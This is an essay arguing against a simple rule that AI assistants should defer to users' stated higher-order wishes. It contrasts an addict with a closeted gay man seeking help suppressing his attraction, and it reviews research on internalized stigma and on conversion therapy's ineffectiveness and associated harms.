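# When shame makes people disown their desires: conversion therapy and the limits of deferring to a user's higher-order wishes

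## What is the rule of deference, and what is the counterexample?

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. If a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to be free of that craving, the first desire is first-order and the other is second-order. Most people have many desires of both kinds. The two levels often agree, as when someone loves her work and is glad that she does. When they conflict, anyone who wants to help has to decide which desire to help with.

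The designers of AI assistants have to make that decision in advance. A common proposal is that the assistant should side with the desire that the person endorses on reflection. The simplest version is the rule of *deference*, under which the assistant should act on a user's *stated higher-order wish* whenever it conflicts with a first-order desire. A stated higher-order wish is a second-order desire that the user tells the assistant about and asks it to serve. The rule gives a good answer for an addict who wants to quit. Many people think it gives a much worse answer for a man who was taught growing up that attraction to men is shameful and who asks for help getting rid of it, even though his request has the same form as the addict's.

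### The unwilling addict

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will separates persons from other creatures, whereas many philosophers had said it was the ability to reason. In his view, other animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate, but only humans seem to form desires about their desires.

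Lecture notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's definitions. A person's *will* is whichever first-order desire actually moves the person to act. Some second-order desires have no bearing on the will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, so as to understand it, without wanting it to make him take any drug. A *second-order volition* is the wish that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt thought second-order volitions essential to being a person, and he called a creature without them a "wanton". A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt put all nonhuman animals, young children and some adults in this class.

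He illustrated the difference with drug addicts. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the *unwilling addict* as having two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one not to, and wanting the desire to abstain to be her will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about the outcome. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would not change it.

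For Frankfurt, having free will means having the will one wants to have. The unwilling addict does what he wants when he takes the drug, but only in the sense that one of his desires moves him to take it. His will is not free because he doesn't want that desire to move him, and he can sensibly say that he is moved by "a force other than his own". Treating a desire one has as alien, wrong or not really one's own in this way is *disavowal*. The willing addict differs only in his attitude to the craving. He endorses the desire that moves him, so he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will".

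The paper is about freedom and personhood, so getting from it to a rule for helpers requires a further step: assuming that if the craving is not the addict's own, somebody who satisfies it has done nothing for *her*. This step is easy to miss because it feels so natural. Philosophers have disputed even the earlier claim that a desire gains authority by being about another desire.

### Why an assistant might defer

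Part of the appeal is respect. An assistant that helps the unwilling addict to quit imposes no theory of healthy living on her, because she supplied the goal herself. Nor does deference require the assistant to lecture the willing addict, who has disowned nothing. (Whether it should help him buy drugs is another matter, and other rules would have to settle it.)

The rest of the rule's appeal comes from a known fault in software that learns what people want by watching what they do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives several reasons not to treat these "revealed preferences" as authoritative, including that people want things that harm them and that preferences adapt to circumstances. It considers informed preferences as a better target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may satisfy a user's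 short-term goals while harming their long-term well-being, and that the risk is greatest where a company earns money from short-term gratification. In Frankfurt's terms, such an assistant would treat its user as a wanton. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the term to single actions, so that a person acts wantonly when the desire that moves her does not result from any second-order volition. Much late-night scrolling probably fits this description.

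Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, makes this case for recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a person sees next. These systems learn mainly from clicks, likes and viewing time, which are weak evidence of what a person endorses. Someone might spend twelve seconds on a video because he enjoyed it, because it caught his eye though he thinks it a waste of time, because he hated it, or because his spouse had started talking to him. Brown therefore wants recommenders to ask people what they would like to see. He also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. This is decent evidence that second-order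 desires about phones are common and that people will act on them if given a tool. But hardly anybody thinks the desires people disown about their phones might be worth keeping.

Engineers have started to build the idea into products. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that aligns a video feed with the user's "reflective preferences". When a user dislikes a video, the software suggests a preference she can create on the spot, stores it on a page where she can edit it, and adjusts the feed to match. For conversational assistants, *Position* (2026) argues that if a model gives advice about people's lives, developers cannot optimize it mainly to please the user in the next turn. It leaves open how an assistant can support a person's agency "without simply deferring". In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith apply a related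 test only to reliance on the model, which they accept in forms that users "would endorse on reflection". They set no general rule of deference, and they ask the model to weigh users' autonomy together with their long-term flourishing.

These proposals differ in how they treat reflective endorsement and stated higher-order wishes. *Reflective endorsement is* the approval that a person gives to a desire, or would give, after thinking it over, while a stated higher-order wish is only what the person has said. Askell and Carlsmith use the hypothetical "would endorse". Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also aim at values that people reflectively endorse, and they treat preferences as continually reshaped by interaction with the software. Brown conflates the two notions by defining second-order desires as the ones "that we reflectively endorse". But a person can want to be rid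 of a desire without ever having examined that wish, much as someone can dislike their own accent because a schoolteacher did. An assistant can see what users say but has to guess what they would endorse on reflection, so in practice a rule about endorsement easily becomes a rule about stated wishes.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that nobody can say what acting in a person's best interests means without considering the person's preferences about their own preferences. They add in a footnote that a weak preference of this kind "should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference". They also give an example that isn't a craving or a bad habit. People can notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish to be without them. This wish rests on a moral belief, quite possibly one that parents or teachers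 instilled, but most people would still want an assistant to help with it.

### Mimi and Larry

One of the questions at the end of the Pomona notes has students think of a case in which a person wishes she lacked certain first-order desires but would be freer acting on them than acting on the wish. A 2009 blog post about "wanting to want" contains a good candidate, alongside the case of an addict.

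Mimi is addicted to heroin. She spends much of her time wanting it, which upsets her, and she wants not to want it. She may go into rehab to make the wanting stop. Larry is gay and in the closet. He was raised to believe that homosexuality is gross and wrong. He is attracted to his neighbor Ted, and the attraction repels him whenever he notices it. He desperately wants not to have it.

In Frankfurt's terms, Mimi has a first-order desire for heroin and Larry has a first-order desire for Ted. Each also has a second-order desire to be rid of the first-order one, and so, presumably, a volition that it should not move them to act. Each disavows the desire, but it persists. Suppose both ask an assistant for help. Mimi asks it to block her dealer's number, and Larry asks it to block Ted's. Both also ask it to plan their evenings so that they are never alone with the desire, and to remind them each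 morning why they want to stop. An assistant that followed the rule of deference would have no basis for distinguishing the requests. The qualification about strength from Franklin and colleagues doesn't change this, because Larry's wish is strong.

Yet many readers react to the two cases in opposite ways. With Mimi, they side with the second-order desire and see the desire for heroin as foreign to her. With Larry, they readily accept the post's suggestion that he is a gay man whose upbringing gave him a foreign second-order desire. Few believe the alternative, that he is a natural homophobe whose urges are wearing away his real personality. A comment thread is not a survey, though, and the commenters under the post did not all agree. One imagined a pill that changed sexual orientation and thought he could find reasons both for and against Larry taking it.

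*Internalized stigma* is the contempt that members of a group feel for themselves when they adopt society's contempt for the group. Larry has it, and he is asking an assistant for a homemade version of *conversion therapy*, which is any practice that aims to change or suppress a person's sexual orientation. Many definitions also include gender identity. The main health professions reject conversion therapy even when the client requests it.

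Larry's case is awkward for anyone who identifies the real person with their second-order desires. Brown writes that these desires make up the person we "really are", even when they fail to direct the will. One of his examples is an unhappy lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deep down wants to paint. Her parents' influence lies in the desire she disowns, whereas in Larry's case it lies in his disowning of his attraction to Ted. Brown's account of second-order desires would make that attraction a lapse from Larry's true character, just as buying another pack is a lapse for a smoker who wants to quit. But Brown also counts self-understanding as part of authenticity. His example is Hao, a married bisexual man who comes to want to explore that side of himself as his social media feed fills up with LGBTQ+ content. If Larry had Hao's feed and told the software what he wanted,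 deferring to him would mean removing those videos, while concern for his self-understanding would be a reason to leave them in.

According to a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, people judge that the unwilling addict's craving lies outside her *true self*, the part of her they take to be who she really is, because it is a craving for heroin. Her rejection of the craving doesn't affect their judgment. If this is right, her case was never good evidence for deference, because the rule only happened to match people's intuition about her.

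### The argument

The counterexample can now take the form of an argument.

1. Deference settles what an assistant should do from structure alone: which desire is about which, whether they conflict, and which one the user asks the assistant to serve.
2. Mimi's desires and Larry's desires have the same structure.
3. So, if deference is true and complete, an assistant should help Larry to get rid of his attraction just as it should help Mimi to get rid of her craving.
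4. An assistant should help Mimi to get rid of her craving, and it should not help Larry to get rid of his attraction.
5. So deference is false, or it is incomplete.

The fourth step requires only that the assistant not do the particular thing Larry has asked for. The assistant doesn't have to side with his first-order desire, tell him that he is gay and ought to be glad of it, or encourage him to knock on Ted's door. Someone could accept this step without knowing what the assistant should do for him instead.

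There are three ways to respond to the argument. The first is to deny the match in step 2 and argue that Larry's desires, examined more closely, have a different structure from Mimi's. Perhaps he really wants to do the right thing and is mistaken about what that is. The second is to deny the difference in step 4, either by holding that Larry should be helped as he asks or by doubting that Mimi's wish deserved automatic help. The third is to accept the conclusion and amend the rule by adding a condition that Mimi's wish meets and Larry's does not, such as one about what the desire is for or how the wish to lose it came about.

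## How does shame make a person want to be rid of a desire?

Larry learned what to think of gay men before he had any reason to suspect he was one. Children pick up contempt for a group as they pick up other beliefs from the adults around them, at an age when they can't judge whether it is justified and it doesn't seem to concern them. *Relationships between internalized stigma and depression and suicide risk among queer youth* (Williams, Hall and colleagues, 2023) lists families, schools, friends, religious groups and the media as places where young people learn that being gay is abnormal, unhealthy or harmful.

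People recognize their own orientation later, and often slowly. Herek, Cogan and colleagues (1997), in *Correlates of Internalized Homophobia in a Community Sample*, surveyed 147 people at a lesbian, gay and bisexual street fair in Sacramento. On average, the men remembered first being attracted to another male at about ten, deciding that they were gay or bisexual at nearly nineteen, and first telling somebody at twenty-one. So a typical man in this group felt the attraction for eight or nine years before he named it, and probably had little but other people's opinions to go by. Once he named it, whatever he believed about gay men became a belief about himself.

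In *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations*, the psychologist Ilan Meyer (2003) places internalized stigma within a broader theory of *minority stress*, the extra stress that people face because they belong to a stigmatized group. Meyer arranges the sources of this stress by how close they are to the self. The furthest are events such as being assaulted or fired. Next is the expectation of rejection, which keeps a person on guard even when nothing happens. Concealment is closer still, and internalized stigma is the closest. A person who has internalized stigma sees himself as he imagines others would, even when he is alone.

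Concealment also makes the contempt harder to unlearn. A man who hides his attraction to men avoids being seen with gay people, so he meets few who might change his mind about them.

This explains why Larry thinks badly of himself, but not why he wants the attraction gone instead of simply resolving never to act on it. Many psychologists follow the psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis, who in 1971 distinguished guilt, a bad feeling about something one did, from shame, a bad feeling about what one is. A man who feels guilty about lying to his sister can confess and stop lying, but if he is ashamed of what he is, he has nothing to confess or stop, so he hides or tries to become somebody else. Larry has done nothing with Ted. He objects to the attraction itself because he takes it as proof of the kind of person he is, and so he ends up with a second-order desire not to have it.

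Guilt and shame are not always this easy to separate. Someone who believes that lust itself is a sin can feel guilty about a desire. *Internalized Sexual Stigma and Mental Health Outcomes* describes an earlier study by Meyer of 741 openly gay men in New York, in which internalized stigma was associated with guilt, demoralization and suicidality. Addicts feel shame too, so shame alone doesn't distinguish Larry from Mimi.

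### Measuring internalized stigma

Herek and colleagues measured internalized stigma, which they and many others call internalized homophobia, with nine statements that people rated from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". In one, the respondent calls being gay "a personal shortcoming for me". Another, from the men's version, is "I have tried to stop being attracted to men in general". Others are about accepting a chance to become completely heterosexual and wanting professional help to become straight. Six of the nine describe a wish or an attempt to change, because researchers derived the statements from the criteria for "ego-dystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis that American psychiatrists used in the 1980s for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to be heterosexual.

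A newer and much shorter scale has three statements. *Sexual Identity Development Milestones, Latent Profiles, and Proximal Minority Stressors* gives one as an example: "If it were possible, I would choose to be straight." Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination* and note that every item expresses a desire to be exclusively heterosexual. They chose it partly because it leaves out distress, so any correlation with distress is not built into the questions.

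This makes the scores hard to use as evidence about where the wish comes from. A man who tells a researcher that he would rather be straight gets a high score for internalized stigma for saying so, whatever his reasons. Someone who had reached the wish through years of careful thought would get the same score as Larry. But it also means that when psychologists correlate internalized stigma with depression, they are largely correlating the wish to be straight with depression.

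Some people who are out also have this wish. At the Sacramento fair, where self-acceptance would be expected to be high, 27 of 60 gay men and 15 of 66 lesbians agreed with at least one of the nine statements. Some of them may have been describing the past, since two of the statements are only about whether the person has tried to change.

### Depression, anxiety and the direction of cause

*Internalized homophobia and internalizing mental health problems* (Newcomb and Mustanski, 2010) pooled 31 studies with 5,831 participants. People with more internalized stigma had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The correlation was .27, which means that differences in internalized stigma account statistically for about 7 percent of the differences in symptoms. The link was stronger for depression than for anxiety, and stronger in studies of older people.

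Later reviewers got similar figures. *Internalised homonegativity and depressive symptoms* (Mercan, Güvenç Erdoğan and Cingöz Ulu, 2025) combined 95 results from 13 countries and found a correlation of .30 with depression. It found no sign that the correlation depended on age or on how accepting the country was. For Americans aged 10 to 21, Williams and colleagues found correlations with depression between .19 and .24. Their estimate for suicidal thoughts was only .07, and too imprecise to show whether the true correlation was positive, negative or zero.

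Most of this research measured people only once, so it leaves open whether internalized stigma causes depression or the reverse. Herek and colleagues gave three possible explanations for the link. Internalized stigma may cause depression directly. It may lead people to avoid other gay people and confide in fewer friends, and this isolation may then cause depression. Or a depressed person may become dissatisfied with most things about himself, including his orientation.

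Studies that follow people over time give some support to the last of these. Nguyen, Anderson and Pepping (2024), in *A systematic review and research agenda of internalized sexual stigma*, report that depressive and anxious symptoms predict later internalized stigma. Evidence that stigma predicts later symptoms is weaker than the pooled correlations suggest. *The link between anticipated and internalized stigma and depression* covers 83 studies of several stigmatized groups, including people with HIV and people who are overweight. A link between stigma and depression was straightforwardly supported by 76.7 percent of the studies that took a single measurement, but by only 40 percent of those that followed people over time. Among studies of sexual and gender minorities, 53.6 percent overall supported the link, according to National Elf Service's *The inescapable role of stigma in driving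 depression and distress*.

Gay people who wish they were straight tend to be modestly more depressed than other gay people, but this doesn't establish that a particular man's wish is making him ill. In some people the depression may be contributing to the wish, and for them treating the depression might weaken it.

### What one wish can contain

Suppose Larry is twenty-six and still goes to the church he grew up in. When a friend asks why he wants to be rid of his attraction to men, he gives four reasons. He thinks gay men can't sustain relationships and end up alone. He expects his parents to stop speaking to him and his congregation to reject him if they find out. The thought of two men kissing makes him feel sick. And he believes that God intended sex for marriage between a man and a woman.

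A colleague invites Larry to dinner with her uncle and his partner of thirty years. Larry believes that gay men end up alone, which is false as a generalization, and a few evenings like this could be enough to change his mind. They would not ease his fear of losing his family, which may be accurate. That fear would ease if his mother told him that she had guessed years ago and still wanted him home for Christmas. If she would really throw him out, he needs money, somewhere to live and people who will stay in his life, and learning more about gay men would not give him those.

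He might come to like the uncle and trust his mother and still feel disgust. Meyer thinks that internalized stigma rarely disappears completely, even in people who have accepted being gay, because they learned it so early and keep encountering the attitudes behind it. Attempts to treat it have mostly been disappointing. Nguyen and colleagues found that only three of eight intervention studies reduced internalized stigma significantly, all of them with young people. *The effect of psychological interventions for reducing internalised stigma* reviews 18 randomized trials. Some programs reduced internalized stigma, especially among transgender and bisexual participants, and others had no detectable effect. These programs targeted internalized stigma in general, though, and disgust may respond differently.

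The dinner and the phone call give Larry no reason to revise his religious belief, because he never thought that God's view of sex depended on whether gay couples are happy or whether his mother minds. An argument about scripture, a change in his church's teaching, or a loss of faith might give him one.

People can also take moral arguments of this kind seriously without feeling shame. In an essay in The Point, a gay man describes wondering, after a five-year relationship ended, whether the link between sex and procreation matters morally. He had never felt guilty about his desires, and the idea that sex between a loving couple could be immoral had always been foreign to him. The argument unsettled him even though he was "still unashamedly attracted to other men". He distinguishes disliking gay people from morally condemning what they do, and describes a devout Catholic friend who disapproved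 of his relationship but remained kind to him. But he also thought the condemnation could do more damage than the dislike, and was thinking of teenagers' suicides.

The doctrine, as Larry states it, is about what people do. It gives him a reason not to sleep with Ted, and perhaps to regard the attraction as a temptation, but not to think that having the attraction makes him disgusting. If the other three reasons fell away, he might stop wanting to be straight and want only help with keeping a rule. Or he might not, since some people still want to be straight after long reflection.

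Psychologists have separated some of these parts. *Relationships of familial sexual stigma and family support with internalized homonegativity* describes a questionnaire with separate scores for a lasting negative attitude to oneself, fear of being known as gay, and pessimism about gay relationships. The last two correspond fairly well to Larry's fear and his false belief. But the first score also covers accepting the stigma as part of one's values, so sincere belief in a doctrine and self-contempt could both raise it.

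### When people leave

If hostile surroundings sustain the wish to be rid of a desire, the wish should weaken in people who leave them. The largest comparison comes from a 2017–2018 survey of men who have sex with men across Europe. *Structural stigma and sexual minority men's depression and suicidality* covers 11,831 respondents who had moved to a country with less hostile laws and attitudes than their home country. The longer they had lived there, the less likely they were to report internalized stigma, concealment or isolation. This fits the prediction, but the researchers questioned each man only once, and men who never settled in may have gone home before the survey.

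The Williams Institute's *Religious Affiliation, Internalized Homophobia, and Mental Health* (2012) found that, in a sample of lesbian, gay and bisexual New Yorkers, those whose congregations did not accept gay people had more internalized stigma. How often they attended services made no difference, and their mental health was no worse.

In *Navigating Faith Transitions*, Lefevor and Skidmore (2025) followed 164 LGBTQ+ people who were active Latter-day Saints (Mormons) at the start. Over four years, 40 percent left the church, and average attendance fell from weekly to a few times a year. Involvement with other LGBTQ+ people tended to come before the drop in attendance, which suggests that many found a new community before they withdrew from the church. Leaving had no measurable relation to mental health, so a person in Larry's position would not necessarily feel better if he left.

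Lefevor and colleagues tracked the wish to be heterosexual in 315 current and former Latter-day Saints. About three quarters had tried at some point to change or suppress their attraction. In 2022, 43 were still trying or had stopped within the past year, and by 2024 only 16 of the 43 still fit that description. Yet the group's average wish to be heterosexual fell only from 3.69 to 3.36 on a scale from 1 to 6. Among the other participants it stayed near 2. Evidently, people can stop trying to change long before they stop wishing they were heterosexual. However, most of this group remained in the church setting. Three quarters were members at the start, and on average they attended services almost as often two years later. The findings are also limited because 43 percent of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

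### Exodus International

The best-known people who publicly gave up the wish to be rid of their same-sex attraction had built careers on promoting that wish. Exodus International, a network of Christian ministries founded in 1976, offered to help people with unwanted same-sex attraction. Michael Bussee, one of its founders, left in 1979 after falling in love with another man in the ministry, and apologized publicly in 2007. John Paulk, a former chairman, appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* in 1998 with his wife Anne as a couple who had left homosexuality behind. He disowned that message and apologized in April 2013.

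Two months later Exodus closed. Its president, Alan Chambers, apologized for the harm it had done and admitted that for years he had left his continuing attraction to men out of his story because he was ashamed of it. His shame had eased enough for him to speak openly, but at that point he still held his beliefs about sex and marriage. He did not apologize for them, and he stayed married to his wife.

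These men are a selected sample. Reporters seek out a leader who recants, and hardly anyone hears from members who quietly stayed or left. While Exodus was open, selection favored the opposite testimony, because its leaders' jobs and marriages depended on saying that they had changed. Memory can also distort these accounts. Lefevor and colleagues point out that people who have stopped trying to change may come to see the attempt as especially harmful, while those who are still trying may see it as helpful. Paulk gave both kinds of testimony, fifteen years apart.

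The Exodus leaders show that a person can spend decades wishing to be rid of a desire, defend that wish in public, organize a life around it, and still come to reject it. Their cases can't show how often that happens. Some ministries, unhappy with Chambers's direction, had already broken away in 2012 and formed the Restored Hope Network. Anne Paulk, by then divorced from John, became its director.

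## Did attempts to change sexual orientation work, and what did they do to people?

Therapists, ministers and people working alone have tried for decades to do what Larry is asking for. If it can't be done, or if trying makes people ill, an assistant has a reason to decline, however much authority second-order desires have. Researchers have questioned several thousand people who tried. Most of the studies are weak, and they are biased in different directions, so it matters how each team found its participants.

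### What people tried

In aversion conditioning, a therapist shows a man sexual images of men while giving him electric shocks or a drug that causes nausea, hoping he will come to associate the attraction with pain or sickness. Strizzi and Di Nucci (2023), in *Reply to Sullins (2023) on the Ethical and Human Rights Concerns*, list shocks to the hands and genitals, along with hormone injections, antipsychotic drugs and electroconvulsive therapy. In the 1970s and 1980s, the journal *Behavior Therapy* published articles that tested or endorsed attempts to change sexual orientation, as its own task force acknowledged in *Reckoning With Our Past and Righting Our Future* (2024). The Association for Behavioral and Cognitive Therapies (ABCT, 2022) has apologized for the field's part in developing these treatments.

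Other therapists used talk therapy. They looked for a cause of the client's sexual orientation in the client's past, such as trauma or poor parenting, and tried to resolve it. Some encouraged clients to behave in more stereotypically masculine or feminine ways.

Most attempts involve no therapist. Lefevor and colleagues count prayer, counseling from clergy and exorcism as attempts, along with things people do by themselves, such as avoiding anyone they are attracted to, setting strict rules, suppressing thoughts and punishing themselves for having them. All the studies of the past two decades rely on people's accounts of their own efforts, and none is a clinical trial.

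### People who said they had changed

The best-known evidence in favor of conversion therapy came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had earlier helped remove homosexuality from the official list of mental illnesses. In 2003 he published the results of interviews with 200 people who said therapy had changed their orientation from homosexual to heterosexual. They were highly religious, according to the archived research page *Attempts To Change Sexual Orientation* (2012). The main result, according to Queerty (2012), was that 66 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women had arrived at "good heterosexual functioning".

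Spitzer interviewed only people who already said they had changed, so these figures don't measure how often attempts to change succeeded. He also relied entirely on what those people told him. The journal printed 26 commentaries in the same issue, many of them critical.

In 2012 Spitzer wrote to the journal that he now thought the major criticisms of his study were largely correct. He had wanted to find out whether therapy could change orientation, but realized that his design could not answer this. He had then suggested that the study showed how people in therapy describe change, which he now called "a not very interesting question". The fatal flaw, he wrote, was that he had no way to tell whether the accounts were true, and his reasons for ruling out self-deception and lying had been unconvincing. He apologized to the gay community, and to anyone who had "wasted time and energy" on therapy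 because of his study. Retraction Watch's *Controversial homosexuality “reparative therapy” paper staying put despite author’s regrets* reported that the journal did not retract the paper, even though he had withdrawn his conclusion.

The letter doesn't show that the 200 people were wrong about themselves, and some of them may have changed. But according to Lefevor and colleagues, some reports of change may describe a shift within a bisexual orientation, a new way of seeing one's identity, or simply giving up sex with people of one's own sex.

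More recent favorable studies have similar problems. The sociologist Paul Sullins (2024), in *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change*, questioned 72 extremely religious men who had completed some form of change effort. Of these, 23 (32 percent) reported moving from the homosexual end of the Kinsey scale of sexual orientation to the heterosexual end. Sullins (2026), in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects*, added a comparison group of people who had not had therapy. But all 183 participants reported that their orientation had changed, so this study doesn't measure how often people fail to change either.

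### People who had tried

A better approach is to find people who tried to change their sexual orientation, whatever the outcome. Shidlo and Schroeder (2002) interviewed 202 people who had been through conversion therapy. Nine in ten had seen an individual therapist, and treatment averaged 118 sessions over 26 months. Participants described religious conflict, self-loathing and depression. The study had no comparison group and relied on people's memories.

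Jones and Yarhouse followed people who had entered Exodus ministries and questioned them over time, which avoided some of the problems of relying on memory. On average they found no harm, and a minority of participants reported some change. Those changes seem to have come soon after people joined. If the ministries had been slowly altering attraction, one might expect the change to build up over the years, so an early shift may reflect hope or a new way of describing oneself. This study also had no comparison group.

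*Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Among Current or Former LDS Church Members* (Dehlin, Galliher and colleagues, 2015) is by far the largest of these surveys, with 1,612 online respondents. At least 73 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women had tried to change, usually by several methods and over many years. Fewer than 4 percent of those who tried reported any change in orientation, and almost none said their same-sex attraction had gone away. Among the nine methods in the survey, which included therapy and groups, respondents rated private and religious ones as the least effective and most damaging.

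Some people did report benefits, including less depression and more acceptance of their attraction, even though the treatment was meant to remove that attraction. For almost every method, people who had used it to change their orientation gave it lower effectiveness ratings than people who had used it for something else.

Lefevor and colleagues designed their two-year study of 315 current and former Latter-day Saints to answer complaints about this literature. They published their methods in advance. Their team included conservative and liberal researchers, religious and nonreligious ones, and Yarhouse. They asked participants how attracted they were to men and to women at the start and end of the study, instead of asking whether they had changed.

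Among the 44 people who were trying to change or had recently stopped, average attraction to their own sex was 6.12 on a seven-point scale in 2022 and 6.16 in 2024. Among the others, it went from 6.03 to 6.08. Changes in attraction to the other sex and in sexual behavior also did not differ between the two groups.

The people who were trying to change their sexual orientation were more depressed than the others. On a scale from 0 to 27, they averaged 9.7 at the start and 7.8 two years later, while the others averaged 6.9 and 5.9. Scores for suicidal thoughts and behavior were almost the same in both groups at both times. Lefevor and colleagues think that the effort to change can itself harm health, but they did not measure depression before the efforts began. The people who were trying to change also had less support from friends and more internalized stigma, and either could explain the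 difference in depression.

Studies like these may miss successes, because a man who now considers himself straight is unlikely to answer a survey for gay Latter-day Saints. The true rate of change could therefore be somewhat higher than 4 percent, though nothing in this research suggests it is high. Spitzer's study had the opposite bias, since it missed failures.

### What the reviewers concluded

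In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association finished a two-year review of the research. It found that no study published between 1999 and 2007 was good enough to show whether change efforts worked or were safe. It also concluded that people were unlikely to reduce their same-sex attraction this way, and that some had been harmed. These findings are compatible, because credible accounts from a few people can establish that a treatment hurt them even when there is no comparison to show its average effect.

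Newer reviewers have reached firmer conclusions, though they have had no trials to draw on. Lefevor and colleagues write that change efforts appear ineffective, citing a systematic review by Przeworski and colleagues (2021) and the *Behavior Therapy* task force. *Reckoning With Our Past and Righting Our Future* also links change efforts to serious negative effects. *Humanistic and Economic Burden of Conversion Therapy Among LGBTQ Youths* lists depression, anxiety, self-harm, suicidal thoughts, sexual dysfunction and isolation among the associated problems for young people. Jowett and colleagues (2021), who reviewed the evidence for the British government, found a consistent association with suicidal thoughts and attempts, but warned that people who already had mental health problems might be more likely to seek conversion therapy.

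### Which came first, the therapy or the suicidality?

Blosnich, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Adverse Childhood Experiences, and Suicide Ideation and Attempt*, used a national sample of 1,518 American adults who belonged to sexual minorities and were not transgender. The polling company Gallup had found them by dialing random telephone numbers, so the sample did not depend on churches or gay organizations. About 7 percent (108 people) had received treatment from someone who tried to change their orientation, four in five of them from a religious leader.

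Of the treated people, 84 percent had at some time thought of killing themselves, compared with 73 percent of the rest. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who don't, so the odds here were about 5.3 and 2.8, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio was still 1.92 after Blosnich and colleagues adjusted for childhood adversity, including abuse, which was more common among the treated people and might have explained the difference. For suicide attempts that caused little or no injury, the ratio was 1.88. The margins of error were wide, and the ratio of 1.92 could plausibly have been anything from 1.01, which is practically no difference, to 3.64.

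Sullins (2024), in *Do Sexual Orientation Change Efforts (SOCE) increase suicidal risk for sexual minorities*, collects his reanalysis of the same data and the replies to it. He objects that treatment can't cause something that happened before it. Going by the ages participants gave, 58 of the 89 treated people who had ever had suicidal thoughts first had them before the year of their treatment, and 20 of the 42 who had attempted suicide first did so before that year. Once he took account of this, Sullins found no increase in suicidality after treatment, and in some analyses a decrease.

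However, the researchers had asked people only how old they were when they *last* received treatment. Blosnich, Coulter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Correcting a False Research Narrative* that change efforts often go on for years, so a suicide attempt made before the last session may well have come after the first. If treatment lasted two to four years, nine of the 20 people whom Sullins put in the "before" group could have first attempted suicide during treatment. Four more had attempted suicide again during or after their last treatment.

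Four invented people show what goes wrong. The numbers are ages. The 2020 study used the lifetime count, and the reanalysis used the dated count.

| Person | Treatment began | Last treatment | Suicide attempt | Lifetime count | Dated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 19 | 20 | 16 | Treated, attempted | Attempted before treatment |
| Ben | 15 | 19 | 17 | Treated, attempted | Attempted before treatment |
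| Carl | 16 | 17 | 21 | Treated, attempted | Attempted after treatment |
| Dan | Never | Never | 16 | Untreated, attempted | Untreated, attempted |

Adam and Dan both attempted suicide at 16, before either had any treatment. The lifetime count includes Adam's attempt, which his treatment can't have caused. The dated count correctly leaves it out, but also leaves out Ben's, which happened during his treatment. The dated count still includes Dan's attempt, which makes the untreated group look worse by comparison.

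Rivera and Beach raised this last problem in a commentary on the reanalysis of suicidal thoughts. The reanalysis counted suicidal thoughts over an average of about 15 years for treated people and about 31 years for untreated people. Sullins answered that the extra years matter little, because 78 percent of those who had suicidal thoughts first had them before they were 18. But that seems to make the problem worse. People had their last treatment at 18 on average, so the count leaves out most of the high-risk years for the treated group and includes them for the untreated group.

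Sullins had a better reply to the point about duration. He reran the analysis assuming that treatment had lasted four years, and then six, and still found no significant increase in suicidality. But his estimates did rise, and with only 108 treated people, a real increase could easily fall short of significance. He also suggested several reasons, other than the treatment, for the apparent decrease. For instance, adults who look for therapy when they are in distress may be more resilient than others, so the same improvement might have followed another kind of therapy.

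The parties had much the same argument over an earlier paper, *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (Sullins, 2022). Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a paper with the same title, object that it looked for suicidality in the past year, although the average treated person had finished treatment about 15 years before. They also object that it adjusted for psychological distress. If conversion therapy makes people suicidal by making them distressed, this adjustment removes the effect being studied.

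Sullins is right that the 2020 study doesn't show that treatment caused suicidality, but as his critics say, he hasn't shown that treatment is safe. Rivera and Beach concluded that the survey can't settle the question, partly because people who had died by suicide couldn't take part. Other surveys that ask about people's whole lives also can't show whether the change efforts or the suicidality came first. One of these, *Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Change Efforts for Young People*, found that among 3,948 young people in New Zealand, those who had experienced efforts to change their orientation or gender identity had 2.7 times the odds of having attempted suicide.

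Of Shidlo and Schroeder's 202 participants, 25 said they had attempted suicide before therapy, 23 during it and 11 afterwards. Sullins stresses how few did so afterwards, but therapy lasted just over two years on average, and almost as many people attempted suicide in that time as in all the years before it. This is worrying, though people may also start therapy at the worst point in their lives.

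Researchers can't ethically run a randomized trial, which would answer the question most clearly, because they would be assigning people to a treatment they suspect of making them suicidal. Rivera and Beach recommend following young people from childhood into adulthood and regularly asking about their attractions, mood, suicidal thoughts, family life and any efforts to change. If one of them began trying to change at 16, researchers would match him with someone of the same age and similar history who had not, and record what happened to both from that date. They would also keep track of people who dropped out or died. Even then, the two might differ in some way nobody had measured, such as how frightened they were of their parents.

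### What Larry could expect

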